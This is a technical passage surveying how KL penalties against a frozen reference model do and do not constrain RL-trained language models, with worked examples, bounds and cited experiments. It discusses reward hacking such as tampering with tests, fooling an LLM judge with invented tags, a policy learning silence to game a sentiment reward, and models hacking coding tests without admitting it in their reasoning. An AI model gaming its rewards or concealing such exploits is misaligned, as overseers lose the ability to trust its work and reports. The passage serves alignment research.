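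*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every response with a positive reference probability keeps a positive probability at the optimum. This is correct, but the probability can be tiny. In the three-response example at β = 0.25, the ordinary answer keeps a probability of 0.0006, so a user would almost never see it. Whether that counts as collapse depends on the definition.

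### Mode anchoring and its side effect

GX-Chen and colleagues' fix, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that all good answers are equally probable at the optimum. The designer sets a threshold τ for what counts as good. In each batch, the algorithm picks as its anchor z the good response with the highest reference probability, and then gives every good response y the reward

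$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Responses below the threshold keep their original reward. Substituting the new reward into the formula for π* cancels π_ref(y), so every good response has the same weight as the anchor. With β = 0.25, a correct answer one-ninth as likely as the anchor under π_ref gets a bonus of 0.25 × ln 9 ≈ 0.55.

On the random-integer task, the model learned in many MARA runs to produce 1 and 2 about equally often while keeping the required format. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with one reward model and scored it with another that was not used in training. GRPO scored 1.32, MARA with reverse KL 1.45 and MARA with forward KL 1.60, with standard errors of about 0.1. The number of distinct kinds of answer was 3.96 with GRPO, 4.14 with reverse KL and 4.62 with forward KL, with standard errors of about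 0.25, so only the forward-KL gain is much larger than the noise. A third measure, diversity of meaning, did not improve. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found somewhat more high-scoring molecules than the standard method for the same number of reward evaluations.

MARA can weaken the KL penalty's protection against reward hacking. Suppose an honest program and a program that tampers with the tests both earn a reward of 1, and the reference model writes the honest one nine times as often. Under the ordinary KL penalty, the ratio at the optimum is still nine to one. MARA makes it one to one, because it gives its bonus to rare exploits as well as rare correct solutions. This cancels the difference in probability under the reference model, which was the only thing favouring the honest program. GX-Chen and colleagues chose tasks that measure diversity, so they did not test this risk.

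## What a limit on KL says about any one behaviour

Suppose a prompt asks for something dangerous, and the first word of the response settles whether the model complies. Raising the probability of compliance from 1% to 99% costs

$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.99}\approx 4.5\ \text{nats}$$

The policy incurs this penalty only once, because the two models may agree on every word after the first. If RL instead makes the model slightly chattier, at an average of 0.05 nats per token, the total over a 500-token response is 25 nats. The full-distribution KL penalty depends on how much the probabilities change, not on how much the change matters, so it penalises the harmless shift in tone more than five times as much as the lost refusal.

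RL does seem to make its largest changes in a few places. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compared RL-trained models with their base models on mathematics problems, given identical preceding text. The KL per token was largest at the start of the response and then dropped sharply. The responses were mathematical solutions, not refusals, but they show that a few early tokens can redirect a response, which the base model would then continue in much the same way as the RL-trained model.

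Replacing KL with a bounded measure makes the imbalance worse. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), another token-level comparison of base and RL-trained models, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so that extreme values do not dominate its averages. That is sensible for measurement, but used as a penalty, the divergence would be 0.64 for the lost refusal and roughly 6 for the change of tone.

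### What the limit guarantees

A limit on KL does constrain every behaviour a little. Let s be any signal computed from the response y, such as a classifier's verdict on whether it is a refusal. For a given prompt, the chain rule splits the KL of the whole response into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

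The KL between two models' responses is the sum of the KL between their signal distributions and the average KL among responses that share the same signal value. Neither part can be negative, so the signal's KL can't exceed the response's. This result, the data-processing inequality, applies to anything computed from the output, but not to a probe on the network's activations, because two models can write identical text with different activations.

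Pinsker's inequality turns nats into percentage points. If the behaviour has probability q in the reference model and p in the policy, and the response's KL is at most K, then

$$|p-q|\le\sqrt{K/2}$$

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that a KL budget K can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most σ√(2K), where σ is the reward's standard deviation. For a yes/no signal whose probability rises from q to p, the same argument gives p − q ≤ K/t + t/8 for every positive t. This bound is tightest at t = √(8K), which gives p − q ≤ √(K/2).

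A designer therefore needs a KL of at most 0.02 nats per response to guarantee that no behaviour's probability changes by more than 10 percentage points, or at most 0.0002 nats to guarantee a change of no more than one point. Above 2 nats, the bound exceeds 100 points, so it no longer limits the change.

Pinsker's inequality takes no account of how common the behaviour was to begin with. Solving for the largest p whose yes/no KL from q equals K gives the exact worst case:

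| KL per response (nats) | Pinsker limit on drift | Highest rate, from 10% in the reference model | Highest rate, from 1% | Highest rate, from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 points | 16% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.19 | 31 points | 33% | 12% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 71 points | 69% | 36% | 16% |
| 6 | none | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| 10 | none | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the reference model shows a behaviour with probability q, making that behaviour certain takes ln(1/q) nats of KL, so 10 nats is enough for anything the reference model does at least once in 22,000 responses. A policy reaches these worst cases only if all its KL comes from changing that one behaviour. Most policies won't do this, but the KL figure alone can't rule it out.

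The budgets in published runs sit near the bottom of the table. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 and 10 nats. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied best-of-n sampling, in which a reward model picks the best of n responses from an unchanged language model. The KL there is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000. Even picking the better of two responses costs 0.19 nats, nearly ten times the 0.02 that a 10-point guarantee allows. (Best-of-two can at most double the rate of any behaviour, so 1% can become 2% but not the 12% in the table. Knowing the method can give a much tighter bound than knowing the KL.)

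A harmful change in behaviour can correspond to a small KL divergence. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* comparison, the divergence between exploit rates of 0.6% and 13.9% is only 0.31 nats when outcomes are counted simply as exploit or no exploit.

Averaging over prompts loosens the guarantee further. If dangerous requests make up 1% of the training prompts and all the change happens on them, an average of 0.02 nats allows 2 nats on each dangerous request. At 2 nats, Pinsker's bound on the change in a behaviour's probability reaches 1, so it no longer rules out any change. The KL limit places no bound on changes for prompts that never appear in training.

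KL can still be a good predictor of general forgetting. Lambert describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), who fine-tuned models with both RL and supervised training and measured how much performance they lost on earlier tasks. The KL from the original model, measured only on the new task's prompts, correlated closely with that loss (R² = 0.96). But a single behaviour, such as how often a model refuses, can change a lot without changing an average like this one much.

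### Holding one signal fixed

The chain rule also shows that limiting the KL on one behaviour does not limit the total KL. A targeted penalty can hold the first part at zero while the second part grows without bound.

Suppose a policy refuses dangerous requests 90% of the time, exactly as the reference model does, but ends every refusal with an insult that the reference model adds to one refusal in a million. The KL of the whole response is at least 0.9 × ln(1,000,000) ≈ 12.4 nats. A targeted penalty on drift in refusal probability would be zero, and would stay zero even if the remaining 10% of responses became far more dangerous.

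The penalty doesn't guarantee that those other behaviours will stay the same during training. They may well do so, since they share weights with the one it holds in place and changing them may not increase the reward.

### Why developers allow several nats

Developers chose their KL budgets mostly to limit over-optimisation, not to protect single behaviours. In over-optimisation, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure falls.

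Gao and colleagues made this measurable in 2022 by replacing human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used its labels to train smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score. With d standing for the square root of the KL from the initial policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta' d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta'\log d)$$

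where α and β′ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods (β′ is not the penalty strength). Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β′ and the RL curve at d = e^(α/β′ − 1). RL used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so Gao and colleagues advised against using KL to compare different methods. They also noted that a very small, well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

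They found that runs with different KL penalty strengths all lay on the same curve of gold score against KL, so the penalty only had the effect of stopping training earlier. At a given KL, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They warned that this might depend on their hyperparameters.

More recent results suggest that a KL penalty can help even when training is stopped early. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Qwen2.5 models on general instructions and stopped each run early according to its training win rate. Adding the KL penalty raised the win rate against reference answers, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano, from 21.7% to 27.6% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 44.2% to 52.8% for the 3-billion-parameter one. Penalising the size of the reward gradient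 instead, with no reference model, raised it further, to 29.2% and 59.2%. Some of the benefit credited to staying near the reference model may therefore come from steadier optimisation.

Other work has extended the 2022 curves. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the RL formula also fits methods that learn directly from preference pairs, so overoptimisation occurs even without a separate reward model. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives an intermediate optimum for a softened form of best-of-n with an imperfect reward model, beyond which selecting harder adds more error than reward.

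Aouad and colleagues predicted that the useful KL budget grows like log(pM), where M is the number of preference comparisons behind the reward model and p is the share of possible responses relevant to a given prompt. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, raising M from 600 to 300,000. Peak gold reward grew roughly as the square root of log M, with R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. Growth in log M itself fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so the exact form is less certain than the main finding that gains grow very slowly with data. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates the optimum of the KL objective, not RL training.

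If p is 1%, 300,000 comparisons support a budget of about ln 3,000 ≈ 8 nats, which is 400 times the 0.02 nats needed for a 10-point guarantee. A designer can therefore set the budget correctly for over-optimisation and still have no guarantee about refusals.

Tightening the budget to close that gap is rarely practical. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes how strict token-level constraints stop the policy from learning, while loose ones allow reward hacking. Some researchers have tried constraining a different quantity. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that the main directions of the weight updates changed much more in runs that hacked the reward than in clean ones. Confining the gradients to directions taken from a clean run delayed hacking on mathematics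 tasks.

### When the reference model imitates people

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL limit can fail even if the reference model learned only from people who behave well. The reference model imitates those people, and a policy can be close to the imitator without being close to the people. Suppose people never take some action and the imitator gives it a 1% chance. The KL from the people to the imitator is only 0.01 nats. If a policy copies the imitator, the KL from the policy to the imitator is zero, but the KL from the policy to the people is infinite.

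Their main theorem makes this worse in unfamiliar situations. It needs four premises:

1. In a situation unlike anything in its data, a good imitator cannot rule out actions that people would never take, so it gives them some probability.
2. RL can find those actions and amplify them.
3. Policies that come close to the maximum reward are simple, in the sense that a short program can describe them.
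4. An imitator that prefers simple explanations will be especially slow to rule out simple behaviour.

The proof treats the imitator as a weighted mixture of programs, with weights that halve for every extra bit of length. For any program that predicts people well, there is a second that behaves identically until some new event occurs and then seeks reward. If the second program is Δ bits longer, its weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the first. The two make the same predictions until the event, so earlier data can't change their relative weight. Switching to the reward-seeking policy after the event therefore adds at most about 0.69Δ nats of KL, however safe the people were. More training data helps only as simple events stop being new, which Cohen and colleagues prove happens extraordinarily slowly.

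One experiment used Mixtral-8x7B as both the environment and the reference model. The policy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's, and the reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. Each episode ran to 256 tokens, with a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats on the total KL from the reference model.

The policy learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silence lets more replies fit into the episode. Most of the KL came from the first few turns. After that, silence added little KL because the earlier silent turns made it likely under Mixtral too. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the base model's transcripts to those of the 20-nat policy 89% of the time. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the episodes without raising the total KL budget, silence was at least as frequent as before,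 although the KL per token was lower. For this reason, they recommend that developers track total KL.

The experiment supports the first two premises and, more loosely, the fourth. It does not support the third, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, because silence is simple, but not because it earns high reward. The theorem also concerns an idealised imitator that no one can compute, and the theorem's bound may be large in practice. If a program that plans for reward needs 300 bits, the switch could require about 200 nats, far more than the budgets above. But a long agent episode could accumulate that much, for example over 10,000 tokens at 0.02 nats each.

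The experiment used a hard limit on KL instead of the usual penalty because the researchers could not tune the penalty. Either the reward outweighed the penalty once the policy found a good strategy, or the penalty was so strong that the policy never learned.

To fix this, they propose a pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. In theory, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the people it imitates. Nobody has a practical way to build it at scale.

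### When errors in the reward are heavy-tailed

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward as true utility plus an error. They ask what happens if this reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

In that case a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL as close to zero as one likes. Suppose the chance of a reward above t under the reference model is 1/t³. A policy that gets rewards above 1,000 in 1% of its responses raises its average by about 15, with a KL of 0.15 nats. One that gets rewards above one million in one response in 100,000 raises its average by the same amount, with a KL of only 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, where the chance is e^−t, either policy would have a KL of about 10 nats.

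This is consistent with Pinsker's inequality, because the exploit stays very rare and the average of any yes/no signal barely changes. The average of an unbounded quantity can still change greatly. RL can therefore give such a policy an extremely high score without making it any more useful, on average, than the reference model. Whether the rare exploits do serious damage depends on what they are.

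The evidence so far suggests that current rewards do not have such tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On text generated by Llama 7B-chat, the larger model's scores looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched directly for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have raised the KL divergence by 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. The search was far from exhaustive, and these are small models by 2026 standards.

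A bounded reward, such as a pass/fail check, removes the problem but can cause other errors. For example, capping a trading system's rewards removes the incentive to avoid enormous losses. Bounded rewards also do not prevent ordinary reward hacking, since a program can pass the tests by tampering with them.

Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty makes true utility rise without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility itself is light-tailed and has no upper bound. Gao and colleagues, however, saw utility fall. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because the errors are not independent of utility, since the features that a reward model overrates also make responses worse. If so, KL offers no general guarantee even when the tails are light.

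### When small changes add up over many steps

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes comparing the two policies' occupancy measures rather than their actions. An occupancy measure is how often a policy visits each state, or takes each action there. The paper argues that a designer picks a reward because it tracks the real goal in the situations the existing policy reaches, but a small change in each action can lead, after many steps, to situations where the reward no longer tracks that goal.

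Their clearest case is a simulated insulin controller whose reward includes the cost of insulin. If a policy gives slightly less insulin at each step, its actions stay close to the original policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The table gives the true reward at the best penalty strength for each method (higher is better, and the glucose scores are in thousands).

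| Policy | Glucose control | Pandemic response |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| RL with no penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| KL between actions | −73.4 | −12.20 |
| KL between states and actions visited | −48.9 | −11.73 |

The KL penalty on actions prevented disaster in both simulators but, unlike the occupancy penalty, it did not clearly improve on the original policy at any strength.

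The difference depends partly on whether KL is counted per step or over a whole episode. If the environment responds to both policies in the same way, the KL of an episode is the sum of the KLs at each step. By the data-processing inequality, the KL between the distributions of states the two policies visit cannot exceed that total, so a strict limit on total KL also limits how much the visited states can change. But small KLs at each step add up over a long episode, and a limit low enough to protect the patient may prevent the policy from learning anything.

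Laidlaw and colleagues show that the two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response. They expected the two to differ once developers trained models over many turns or with tools, which is now common. They tested occupancy penalties in simulators and a gridworld, which doesn't establish how well the idea carries over to language-model agents. An occupancy penalty also requires training an extra network to estimate the difference in occupancy.

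They also favour the χ² divergence, which grows with the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. For the change from 1% to 99%, χ² is about 97 and KL is 4.5, so χ² deters a new exploit much more strongly. But like KL, it doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Over a whole response, the harmless 25-nat change of tone would have a χ² of at least e²⁵ − 1, or about 70 billion. In their language-model test, χ² scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, a gap smaller than the spread between KL runs.

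### When the text stays natural and the plan does not

There is also an informal argument that the KL penalty mostly keeps the writing natural. Gibberish is improbable under the reference model at almost every token, so its penalty grows quickly. A bad plan written in good prose may be improbable at only a few tokens, in which case the penalty would remove the gibberish but leave fluent paragraphs that lead to a reward hack.

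Experiments support both points. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, with another language model judging the answers. In their judge-based runs without a penalty, models learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and this model's real accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With a KL penalty, it rose to 55.5% instead. The penalty worked well against this hack, which looked nothing like normal text. But it did not stop Ziegler and colleagues' summarisers from copying sentences, which were fluent. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generating diffusion models, points out that a KL penalty also cannot correct the reward's ranking of two outputs that are equally likely under the reference model.

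The KL penalty does still affect plans. If the reference model would attempt an exploit once in a billion responses, training the policy to attempt it every time requires 20.7 nats of KL, however well the policy writes it up. The penalty is weakest against bad behaviour that the reference model already shows occasionally. If the reference model games the tests in one response in a hundred, training the policy to do so every time requires only 4.6 nats.

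## Choosing the frozen copy and the text it is compared on

The KL needed to make a behaviour certain depends on how often the reference model already shows it, so choosing a different reference model changes the KL needed for every behaviour. The choice of text matters too, because the penalty acts directly only on the tokens and prompts where the training code compares the trained model with the reference.

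### What each checkpoint passes on

Developers typically freeze the model after supervised fine-tuning and before any RL, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says this copy contributes fluency, the habit of following instructions, and a prior over reasonable responses.

A pretrained model is fluent but has few of the habits that later training adds. Suppose RL starts from a chat model that refuses a dangerous request 90% of the time, and the frozen reference is the pretrained model, which refuses 20% of the time. The KL is then 1.15 nats before RL has changed anything, and the penalty pushes the refusal rate down. Starting the policy as an exact copy of the reference avoids this.

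Some reasoning models go straight from pretraining to RL, so the pretrained model is the only copy available. It also has less behaviour worth preserving than a fine-tuned model. Several groups have argued for dropping the KL penalty because models move far from their starting point when they learn long chains of thought. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) replies that this argument mostly applies to models with no supervised fine-tuning. For models that have been fine-tuned, it recommends keeping the penalty for stability and varied outputs.

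Developers can also run RL in stages, for example safety first and coding later. If the coding stage must not weaken the refusals, they need to freeze the copy that already refuses, even though earlier RL shaped it. That copy's faults carry over, and the penalty is weakest against exploits the copy already uses.

The penalty also makes it harder to remove the reference model's faults, especially common ones. Removing a behaviour that the reference model shows with probability q requires a KL divergence of −ln(1 − q) nats, which is 0.05 for a fault in 5% of responses and 2.3 for one in 90%. The penalty therefore barely hinders training away a rare exploit, but it does hinder training away a habit such as flattering the user in almost every reply. Before freezing a candidate, a designer should measure every behaviour that the penalty is supposed to preserve.

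### Replacing the reference during training

As training goes on, the KL term can dominate the loss, and the policy then barely changes. *Scaling Up RL* addresses this with hard resets, which periodically replace the reference model with a recent version of the policy and restart the optimiser.

Sometimes the reference model hinders a change that the developers want. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, trained Qwen3 models to reason in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean or Thai instead of English. They raised the required share of reasoning steps in the new language from 10% to 95%, but the original reference model slowed the switch, so they replaced the reference with the current policy whenever the KL loss passed 0.2. A new exploit could also push the KL loss past such a threshold, and the new reference model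 would then include the exploit.

In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) demonstrate theoretically a less obvious problem with a fixed reference. They construct a prompt for which the base model gives the best response at least one time in six, then apply plain policy-gradient training with exact gradients, so sampling noise is not a factor. The average reward rises steadily, but the probability of the best response falls almost to zero before it recovers. The closer the policy has to get to the maximum reward, the worse this becomes, and the number of training steps grows exponentially.

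A KL penalty against the base model doesn't prevent the collapse. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to get close to the maximum reward, and a weak penalty has little effect until the best response has become very rare. With resets, the penalty can be strong in every round because each round starts where the last one ended. If each round comes close enough to its optimum, the best response stays at least half as likely as in the base model on most prompts. In this theory, though, the best response is the one with the highest measured reward, so if that response is an exploit, resets help the policy find it.

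Ackermann and colleagues compared resetting the reference model with keeping it fixed. They used a larger reward model in place of human judges on TL;DR, a task of summarising Reddit posts, and GPT-4.1-nano as the judge on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the judge rated the policy's response above a reference answer.

| Task and model | Fixed reference | Resets |
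|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.9 | 17.4 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.6 | 27.1 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 52.8 | 49.2 |

Resets helped greatly in three of the four summarisation runs. On general instructions, they made little difference at the two smaller sizes and made results worse at the largest.

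With the smaller Pythia model, Ackermann and colleagues also tried a smaller β and a β that declined during training, but neither worked as well as resets. If resets helped only by stopping the KL term from dominating the loss, a smaller β should have worked just as well.

Their own explanation is that during long rounds the policy settles in flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely change the reward and the reward model is more accurate. In the run they examined closely, the gradient shrank late in each round, after the reward had stopped rising, and the reward model's error fell with it. Another possible reason, based on Huang and colleagues' theory, is that a weak penalty and a series of resets can lead the policy to the same optimum by different paths. With DPO, which learns from preference pairs without a reward model, resets changed win rates by less than two percentage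 points.

### What a replaced reference no longer protects

If every round reaches its optimum with the same β, the policy after i rounds is

$$\pi_i(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,i\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where π_ref is the original copy. This is the optimum for a penalty of strength β/i against that copy, as Ackermann and colleagues also note. Four rounds at β = 1 therefore end where a single run at β = 0.25 would. In the earlier example of an ordinary answer, a better answer and an exploit, the rounds go as follows.

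| Round at β = 1 | Probability of the exploit | KL from the round's own reference (nats) | KL from the original copy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 2.84 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 4.35 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.02 | 4.57 |

The training software normally logs the KL against the current reference. By the fourth round this KL has fallen to 0.02 nats, which looks very safe, although the policy now produces the exploit almost every time. The reference does too, so the penalty no longer discourages the exploit and would even penalise a later attempt to remove it.

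After a reset, the penalty still limits how fast the policy changes, but it no longer pulls the policy back toward the original behaviour that RL had already changed. A developer who uses resets should keep the original copy, measure the policy's KL from it, and compare important behaviours against it. Ackermann and colleagues found that resets can improve the quality of summaries, but they did not test whether refusals or honesty survived.

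### A reference that follows the policy

Instead of replacing the reference all at once, Zhang and Ba move it a little at a time. Their anchor is an exponential moving average of the policy's weights:

$$\theta_{\text{anchor}}\leftarrow\eta\,\theta_{\text{anchor}}+(1-\eta)\,\theta$$

With η = 1, the anchor never changes. They recommend η = 0.99 with an update every 10 training steps, so the original weights make up half of the average after about 690 steps and 1% after about 4,600.

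Zhang and Ba analyse the method by assuming that the reward gradient is constant and the KL grows with the square of the distance between the two sets of weights. Let α be the learning rate and c the curvature of the KL in some direction. The gap between the policy and the anchor in that direction settles if αβc is less than 1 + η, but it oscillates first if αβc is also greater than η.

Their equations also give the speed at which the policy keeps moving once the gap has settled. As a fraction of its speed without a penalty, it is

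$$\frac{1-\eta}{1-\eta+\alpha\beta c}$$

With a fixed anchor, the policy eventually stops at a distance where the penalty balances the reward. With a moving anchor, where η = 0.99 and αβc = 0.01, the policy keeps moving at half speed for as long as the reward favours it. A moving anchor therefore limits the policy's speed but not the total distance it moves.

That freedom seems to help a model learn a task, though the evidence here again covers only capability. Zhang and Ba trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics and raised its average accuracy on six test sets from 50.3% with GRPO to 52.8%. Accuracy over 16 attempts also improved, so the gain did not reduce variety.

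A designer can use both kinds of anchor at once. Suppose the penalty has strength β₀ against the original copy and β₁ against a reference that the training code keeps resetting. The policy stops changing when

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta_0}$$

This is the optimum for the frozen original copy alone, so the moving reference affects only how quickly the policy gets there. With β₀ = 1, the exploit in the example stays at 0.15 however many resets follow.

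Ordinary PPO-style training combines a reference penalty with clipping. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues note that the trade-off between the two has had little study. They replace both with a single weighted supervised loss and report better alignment and stability than standard RL from human feedback.

### Choosing which tokens count

The standard penalty covers every token the policy writes. In a tool-using episode, the transcript also contains text from other sources, such as search results, and Zhang and Ba leave that text out of the RL loss. Including it in the penalty would train the policy to match the reference model's predictions of text that neither model wrote.

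A few of the policy's own tokens may need to change much more than the rest. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) studied this with an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained from scratch to add numbers by writing out each step. They then used RL to teach it to add longer numbers, rewarding only a correct final answer. Most of its mistakes came at a few "critical tokens", where it had to deal with the extra digit and tended to treat the number as shorter than it was. The pretrained model was also much less certain at these tokens than elsewhere.

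Vassoyan and colleagues therefore weighted the KL at each position by the reference model's certainty:

$$w=\Big(1-\frac{H}{H_{\max}}\Big)^{\kappa}$$

H is the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution, H_max is its largest possible value, and κ controls how strongly entropy reduces the penalty. The penalty stays almost at full strength when entropy is low and shrinks as entropy rises.

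They tested this on a model that had learned to add numbers of up to seven digits and now had to add eight-digit ones. The weighted penalty gave clearly higher accuracy than the standard one. Under the standard penalty, the model's probability of choosing correctly at two critical tokens kept falling back to its starting level, while under the weighted penalty it rose and stayed high.

Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment used one small model on a very simple task. The formula would also need some adjustment for a large model. With a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, a reference model that splits its probability evenly between two tokens still counts as 94% certain. The weight would then be 0.54 at κ = 10 and 0.05 at κ = 50.

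The weighting also carries a safety risk, because the formula depends on the reference model's uncertainty and not on how harmful the response could be. If the reference model is equally likely to start its response to a dangerous request with "Sure" or "Sorry", the weighting reduces the penalty on that word. The penalty therefore protects a habit of refusing only where that habit is already firm.

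### Choosing which prompts count

The penalty can also vary from prompt to prompt. Zhou (2026) proposes this in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* to fix a side effect of RL on automatically checked answers. Such training often raises pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right, but lowers pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is right.

Zhou traces the loss to "boundary" prompts, which the base model solves less than 10% of the time but has more than a 40% chance of solving within 256 attempts. If the base model succeeds 1% of the time, a group of eight rollouts contains no correct answer 92% of the time. All eight then earn the same reward, so they give GRPO no training signal. Updates on other prompts still change the shared weights, and the model can stop producing the rare correct answer before training reinforces it.

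Zhou's method, Per-Problem Base Anchoring, samples eight answers to each prompt from the frozen base model. If at least one is correct, the prompt gets the ordinary GRPO loss with no KL penalty. If none is correct, the prompt contributes only a KL penalty towards the base model. This test protected about 70% of the prompts. Zhou repeated the test every 100 steps because eight samples give a very noisy estimate.

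The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, with three seeds. The last column of the table comes from a separate study of 3,000 prompts. The lower five rows each report a single run.

| Training | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) | Change in pass@256 on boundary prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | – |
| GRPO without KL | 25.1 | 68.3 | −39 |
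| GRPO with the prompt-level anchor | 29.0 | 73.0 | +2 |
| GRPO with KL on every prompt | 23.8 | 70.3 | −18 |
| Leaving out the protected prompts | 26.7 | 70.5 | −12 |
| Protecting a random 70% of prompts | 22.4 | 69.7 | −24 |
| Stopping GRPO early | 25.0 | 70.2 | −16 |
| Protecting only labelled boundary prompts | 28.5 | 74.1 | +5 |

After GRPO training, the model failed on an average of 654 boundary prompts that the base model could solve, compared with 91 for the anchored version. (Another table in the paper gives only 201 lost prompts across all difficulty levels, so the counts presumably cover different sets.) Applying the KL penalty to every prompt prevented some of these losses but lowered pass@1. Zhou tried only one strength for this global penalty, so better tuning might have brought it closer to the anchored version.

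Zhou's penalty uses the k1 estimator, which on average barely pulls the model towards the base model if the software simply differentiates it as part of the loss. The test for protection depends on the automatic checker, so a prompt that the base model can pass by cheating would count as solved. The method would then remove the penalty on the prompts where reward hacking is easiest.

The same design could protect refusals by applying a strong KL penalty and no task reward to dangerous requests, and no KL penalty to other prompts. The optimal policy on the dangerous requests would then match the reference model, though training on other prompts could still change the responses to them because the weights are shared. Zhou tested only mathematics, with one model family.

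None of this covers prompts missing from the RL data, and the data for a coding run may contain no dangerous requests or everyday conversation. The remedy is to add a separate pool of ordinary prompts, which are used only to compare the model with the frozen copy and carry no reward.

The usual reverse KL requires the policy to write fresh responses to the pool's prompts during training. Alternatively, the reference model can answer each prompt once before training, and comparing the two models on those saved responses gives a forward KL. The saved responses still contain behaviour that the policy has stopped producing. Zhou mentions replaying base-model samples for this reason, since a penalty on the policy's own rollouts can't restore an answer that no longer appears in them. However, forward KL is weaker against new exploits, and any pool protects behaviour only on the kinds of prompt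 it contains.

### When the penalty covers the reasoning

Whether the KL penalty includes the chain of thought matters for safety. In June 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*, which follows up an observation from Golechha and colleagues' earlier work on emergent misalignment. That work compared β = 0 with β = 0.02 on a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model.

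UK AISI trained models on coding problems so hard that the models solved fewer than 2% of them at the start. The environment had three security holes that let a program pass the tests without solving the problem. The system prompt described these hacks and asked the model not to use them. The reward depended on passing the tests, plus a small extra reward for putting the reasoning inside the right tags. A language model read each response and judged whether the reasoning matched what the code did. UK AISI calls a response unfaithful when they don't match, for example when the model hacks without mentioning it.

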